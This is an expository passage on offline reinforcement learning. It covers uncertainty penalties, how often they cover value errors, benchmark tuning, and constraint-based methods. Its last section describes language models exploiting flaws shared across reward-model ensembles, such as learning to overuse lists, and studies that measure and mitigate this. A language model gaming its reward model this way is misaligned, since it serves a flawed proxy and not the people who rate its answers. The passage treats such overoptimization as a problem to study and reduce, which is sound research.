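The length of training should be one of the fixed settings because offline training is often unstable. Buckman and colleagues saw performance oscillate wildly between rounds of updates, and few of their runs converged. Some did well early and then collapsed. Stopping at the round with the best return would implicitly use the real environment.

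A penalty that fails in the simulator cannot be guaranteed to work in general, and even one that passes may fail in an environment with other kinds of error, such as a real machine with a fault the simulator leaves out.

### Coverage after selection

Testing lower bounds on policies picked at random can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true value of 5, and the lower bounds hold for 950 of them, which is 95% coverage. The bounds that hold are at most 5, and the 50 that fail are above 5. Choosing the policy with the highest lower bound therefore always selects one whose bound is wrong.

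Real differences between policies reduce this selection effect but do not remove it. Suppose ten policies have a true value of 8 and the other 990 have a true value of 5. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and each lower bound is 1.645 below the estimate, which gives 95% coverage for any single policy. The highest lower bound usually belongs to one of the ten better policies, but usually to one whose estimate is too high. The chance that this bound is no higher than the policy's true value is about 57%.

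Training by gradient descent searches through far more than 1,000 policies and moves towards those whose penalties are too small for their errors. The tester should therefore measure coverage for policies produced by the full training procedure. Calculating a bound from records not used to choose the policy, for instance by importance sampling, also avoids the problem.

### Why a good fit to the dataset is not enough

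*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small Bellman residual is poor evidence of an accurate value function. The residual is the gap between the function's estimate at each record and the reward plus γ times its own estimate at the next state, so we can compute it from the log without a simulator. Many papers call this gap the Bellman error, but "residual" is a better name because the gap does not involve the true update.

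One reason is that errors on the two sides of the comparison can cancel. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 10 too high in every state has a residual of 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. An estimate that is alternately 1 too high and 1 too low along the policy's path has a residual of 1.99. The second estimate's errors are a tenth the size of the first's, but its residual is about 20 times larger.

The other reason is missing data. If the policy takes an unrecorded action in the next state, a network can give that action any value c, give the recorded state-action pair the reward plus γc, and still have a residual of zero. Even when the log contains every action the policy takes, it may lack some outcomes. For the machine with no recorded breakdowns, the inflated value of 10 fits every record exactly, so its residual is zero.

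### Penalties from a learned model

Some offline methods train networks to predict the reward and next state, then train the policy on trajectories simulated with these networks. MOPO, a method from 2020, subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty score from each simulated reward. MOReL, from the same year, ends a simulated trajectory in a low-reward state when the score is too high. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both methods give a lower bound on the policy's value if the score is at least as large as the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state.

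For the machine without recorded breakdowns, this distance is 0.1, the difference between the true breakdown probability and the predicted one. A next-state distribution that is off by 0.1 can change a Bellman update by at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, which equals the Bellman error at the fitted value of 10. A penalty of that size would be valid, but nobody can calculate the distance without knowing the true probability.

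The algorithms therefore use substitutes. Each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts an average next state and the amount of noise around it, and the penalty is the largest predicted noise. MOReL uses the largest disagreement between two networks' average predictions. In an ablation, *MOPO* (2020) found that predicted noise and ensemble disagreement worked about equally well on standard benchmarks, and that both worked much better than no penalty. It also tested a penalty equal to the model's true prediction error, which only a simulator can supply. Such a run is useful in any test because it shows how much a better uncertainty estimate could improve performance.

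In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared these penalties with the models' true errors. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and measured the errors on datasets that other policies had collected. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each simulated step in the real environment.

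The following table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if the penalty puts all state-actions in the same order as the error and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
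| Largest disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation combining noise and disagreement | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

On HalfCheetah, all three penalties tracked the error much less closely on trajectories from policies that exploited the model. On Hopper, there was almost no change. Two other proposed penalties had correlations close to zero on HalfCheetah in both tests.

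Even the harder test is lenient. The policies were trained without a penalty, so training did not push them toward places where the penalty was too small. Rank correlation also does not measure size, so a penalty equal to a hundredth of the error everywhere would have a correlation of 1 but would never cover the error.

Lu and colleagues also found that model errors along a simulated trajectory came in spikes, from which the trajectory often recovered, rather than building up steadily. The penalties were better at detecting these spikes than at detecting state-actions far from the data. This may suit someone who wants to avoid model errors, since a model can be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. But it also means that a low penalty doesn't show that the policy has stayed close to the data.

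### How often the penalties cover the error

Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024), in *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured coverage directly for policies already trained against the penalty. They ran each policy for ten episodes in the real environment, took every tenth step, estimated the true Bellman update from 1,000 samples, and checked whether the penalty was at least as large as the error.

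They compared three penalties. Their version of MOPO's penalty is the variance of the predicted next state. MOBILE samples several next states from the model and uses the variance of the resulting value targets. Their own method, MOMBO, avoids sampling by passing a normal distribution over next states through the value network layer by layer, then subtracting a multiple of the resulting standard deviation.

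The tests used 12 datasets from D4RL, a public collection for offline learning, with four kinds of data for each of three simulated robots. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Penalty | Steps where it covered the error, average | Range over the 12 datasets | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 6% | 1% to 14% | 67.6 |
| MOBILE | 33% | 3% to 85% | 79.8 |
| MOMBO | 41% | 16% to 74% | 79.5 |

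An uncertainty quantifier with δ = 0.05 would cover every step in at least 95% of datasets. None of these penalties comes close to that. On all 12 datasets, each penalty was smaller than the error on average. For MOPO on random data from a walking robot, the average shortfall was about 170 million, which suggests that the value estimates had diverged. Akgül and colleagues conclude that the two older methods use larger margins than theirs, but their figures suggest the opposite, since a larger margin would have reduced the shortfall.

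A policy can perform well even when its penalty rarely covers the error. On one hopping dataset, MOBILE's penalty covered the error at only 3% of steps, yet the policy scored 105, above the expert. On the random walking data, MOMBO's penalty covered the error at 74% of steps, and the policy scored 21.5. Choosing good actions requires only that the penalty be larger for actions with worse estimates, so a benchmark score can't show whether the penalised estimate is a lower bound.

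Akgül and colleagues also derive a bound for penalties that rely on sampling, and it is extremely loose. With N sampled next states, the bound on the error of the Bellman update is

(product of the weight norms of the value network's layers) × Rmax/(1−γ) × √( 8 ln(4/δ) / ⌊N/2⌋ ),

where Rmax is the largest reward per step and ⌊N/2⌋ is N/2 rounded down. For HalfCheetah they take Rmax as 11.7 and γ as 0.99, so no value exceeds 1,170. MOBILE uses ten samples. At δ = 0.05 the bound is then about 3,100 times the product of the norms. Even if that product were 1, the bound would be more than twice the trivial one. With a product of 100, it would take about 700,000 samples per update just to match the trivial bound.

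Their bound for MOMBO needs no samples and holds with certainty. But both proofs assume the model's predicted distribution of next states is the true one, so they bound only the error from passing that distribution through the value network. Neither bound depends on the number of records. If the model's training records contain no breakdowns, the theorem doesn't cover the resulting error in its predictions, so the bound can hold with certainty even though coverage in the table is low.

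### Benchmark scores and the prediction of 2020

Buckman and colleagues ran their deep-learning experiments only with policies kept near the data. They predicted that better uncertainty estimates would bring "dramatic performance improvements" and make the near-data methods obsolete. Staying near the data can hurt performance, as it did in one of their own games, a simplified version of Freeway. Their near-data algorithm barely improved on imitation there, while plain value estimates were close to optimal when the data contained a moderate amount of random play.

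On D4RL's robot locomotion tasks, methods that subtract an uncertainty estimate have since overtaken methods that lower values outside the recorded data without estimating uncertainty. COMBO represents the second group in the table. The older scores come from Lu and colleagues and the newer ones from Akgül and colleagues, who used a later version of the datasets.

| Method | Subtracts an uncertainty estimate | Older datasets | Newer datasets |
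|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Yes | 34.2 | 67.6 |
| MOPO with settings tuned per dataset | Yes | 65.2 | |
| COMBO | No | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| MOBILE | Yes | | 79.8 |
| MOMBO | Yes | | 79.5 |

The tuned version of MOPO does not lead on every task. Lu and colleagues also tested it on a simulated hand that manipulates a pen or a hammer, using data that came partly from human demonstrations. CQL, a 2020 method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions without an uncertainty estimate, scored higher on five of the six datasets. On the expert pen data, CQL scored 107 and the tuned MOPO scored 50.6.

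Much of the progress in the table also depends on tuning. The search that raised MOPO's score from 34.2 to 65.2 chose the type of penalty, its multiplier, the number of networks and the length of the simulated trajectories separately for each dataset. Using the same settings on all 12 datasets gave 49.0, and using the better of two sets of settings on each dataset gave 57.8. On the six datasets where the search chose the combined standard deviation as the penalty, the best multiplier ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. Someone with only a fixed dataset can't run such a search by comparing real returns. A multiplier derived from a theorem would not need the search.

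Buckman and colleagues pointed out that tuning the strength of pessimism requires running policies in the environment, which offline learning rules out. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that this kind of tuning was still widespread and usually undocumented. Published scores therefore reflect the tuning budget as well as the algorithm. *Less Tuning, Better Planning* makes the same criticism of methods that plan with a learned model while the policy is running.

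Jackson and colleagues propose counting the episodes used for tuning. Each of a method's settings must have a stated range that is the same for every dataset. The evaluator trains 20 policies with settings drawn from these ranges, picks eight at random, and lets a selection algorithm run them one episode at a time. After each episode, the evaluator reports the true average return of the policy that currently looks best. The resulting curve shows how performance depends on the number of real episodes, and its left end shows performance when almost none are available. They also observe that no method does well on every dataset.

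Akgül and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller scale. They mixed random data with various amounts of data from better policies and used the same multiplier for every method and task. The average scores were 34.8 for MOPO, 45.4 for MOBILE and 45.1 for MOMBO. These datasets are harder than the standard ones, so tuning explains only part of the fall from 79.8 and 79.5.

In the more recent *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) use no penalty. They train a policy to do well on average over an ensemble of learned models. The policy's choices depend on what has happened so far, so it can adapt after deployment. In their simplest example, a log contains only one of two actions, which gives a reward half the time. A policy trained with a large enough penalty always chooses the recorded action. Their policy briefly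 tries the other action and keeps using it if it gives more reward. This loses a little reward when the unknown action is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

The NEUBAY algorithm uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to stop a simulated trajectory. Long trajectories reduce overestimation because the value network's estimate enters only at the end, with weight γ^H after H steps. At γ = 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after five steps and 0.08 after 256. But errors in the model can accumulate along the trajectory, so NEUBAY stops it where the networks disagree too much. A stopping rule needs a score that is higher where the model is worse, but the score need not be a bound. On 33 datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set the best known score on seven of them. It did best on low-quality data. Because it maximises average performance over the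 models, it gives no lower bound and accepts risks that a pessimistic method would avoid.

The 2020 prediction has only partly come true. Uncertainty penalties now lead on the locomotion tasks, and Ghasemipour and colleagues had similar success with mazes, but these penalties are not the principled estimates that Buckman and colleagues had in mind. Near-data methods remain competitive on human demonstrations and Atari games. Some algorithms combine the two ideas. For example, Wu and colleagues' dropout method adds uncertainty weights to BEAR, which keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones.

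### Uncertainty as a constraint

If the uncertainty estimate is unreliable, it may be safer to use it to limit how far the policy can depart from the data. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) make this case in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, deep-SPIBB, chooses in each state the policy π with the highest estimated value among those that satisfy

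the sum over actions a of u(s,a) × | π(a|s) − b(a|s) | ≤ ε,

where b is an estimate of the policy that collected the data. At ε = 0 the result is imitation, however bad u is. A subtracted penalty has no such fallback. As its multiplier grows, the policy increasingly seeks out whatever has the lowest estimated uncertainty, including actions whose uncertainty is low by mistake.

Suppose the log contains only action A, which is worth 5. Action B is worth 0, but the network estimates its value at 9. The uncertainty estimate is 0.1 for A and, mistakenly, 0.05 for B. With a multiplier α, the penalised values are 5 − 0.1α and 9 − 0.05α, so B has the higher value for every α. Under the constraint, moving a share p of the probability from A to B uses up 0.15p of the limit ε. With ε = 0.015, the policy can take B at most a tenth of the time, so it still earns at least 4.5 on average.

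Brandfonbrener and colleagues gave both approaches the same uncertainty estimates and tried four settings of each. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, catching a falling object shown in a small image, and Atari games with 1% of a standard dataset. A version of deep-SPIBB with separate limits for training and deployment beat subtraction on all ten types of pole and catching data. On the pole task, where uncertainty is easier to estimate, it also clearly beat CQL. On Atari, it scored two to four times as high as imitation and about the same as CQL, while subtraction always scored below imitation.

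The comparison by Brandfonbrener and colleagues probably makes subtracting the penalty look weaker than it is. They subtract it only from the targets of recorded state-actions, so unrecorded actions get lower values only if the network happens to generalise that way. Bai and colleagues had already found this form insufficient. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also acknowledge earlier results in which subtraction did as well as the constraint, given good uncertainty estimates and careful tuning.

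It is also unclear how much the learned uncertainty contributed on Atari. Deep-SPIBB computes u(s,a) by dividing the uncertainty about the state by the square root of b(a|s), to mimic a count of visits to the state-action pair. On Seaquest, the action part alone, 1/√b(a|s), worked better than an uncertainty estimate trained on states and actions together. That part depends only on how often the data-collecting policy takes an action in a given state, so a method that uses it alone is a near-data method. Deep-SPIBB also requires a finite set of actions, and nobody has a reliable way to choose ε without running the policy.

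Staying near the data also allows a lower bound that needs no network. The recorded returns come from the data-collecting policy, so they can be used to bound its value directly. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 independent trajectories, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that this value is at most 0.39 below the average recorded return. A policy that moves at most a share p of the probability in any state can lose at most p/(1−γ)² relative to the data-collecting policy, which is 1 for p = 0.01. The average return minus 1.39 is therefore a lower bound for all such policies at once, and it remains valid after one of them is selected. The bound requires knowing the data-collecting policy exactly, and a policy this close to it can also gain at most 1.

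### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face the same selection problem when they train with a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict how much people will like a response. Training moves the language model towards responses with high predicted rewards, and so towards responses that the reward model overrates. Developers can also apply a penalty here with an ensemble of reward models, for example by using the lowest score in the ensemble or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

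Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They treated a larger reward model as the truth, so they could measure the true reward throughout, as a simulator allows in a control task. When they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score, penalised ensembles almost eliminated the fall in true reward caused by selecting from more responses. With reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty for departing from the original language model prevented it without reducing performance. The best result again came from combining an uncertainty penalty with staying close to a known policy.

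The ensembles could not correct errors that all their members shared. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could disagree strongly about a newly trained language model's responses. Ensembles helped, and they helped more when their members differed in pretraining as well as in their final training on human comparisons, but some exploitation remained. For instance, language models trained to be helpful learned to write far more of their answers as lists because every reward model in the ensemble overrated lists.

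Adding members to an ensemble of reward models does not reduce the error they share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 1 and an individual part with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging five members reduces the variance of the individual part to 0.05, so about 95% of the remaining error variance comes from the shared part, which does not affect the spread between members. That percentage approaches 100% as more members are added.

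*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses disagreement between reward models to improve the training data. The method trains a language model to find poor responses that a reward model scores highly, treating disagreement as the sign of an error, and adds these responses to the reward model's training data. This made later training of language models more stable. But a search that relies on disagreement can't find responses that every reward model overrates, so correcting those still requires new human judgements.
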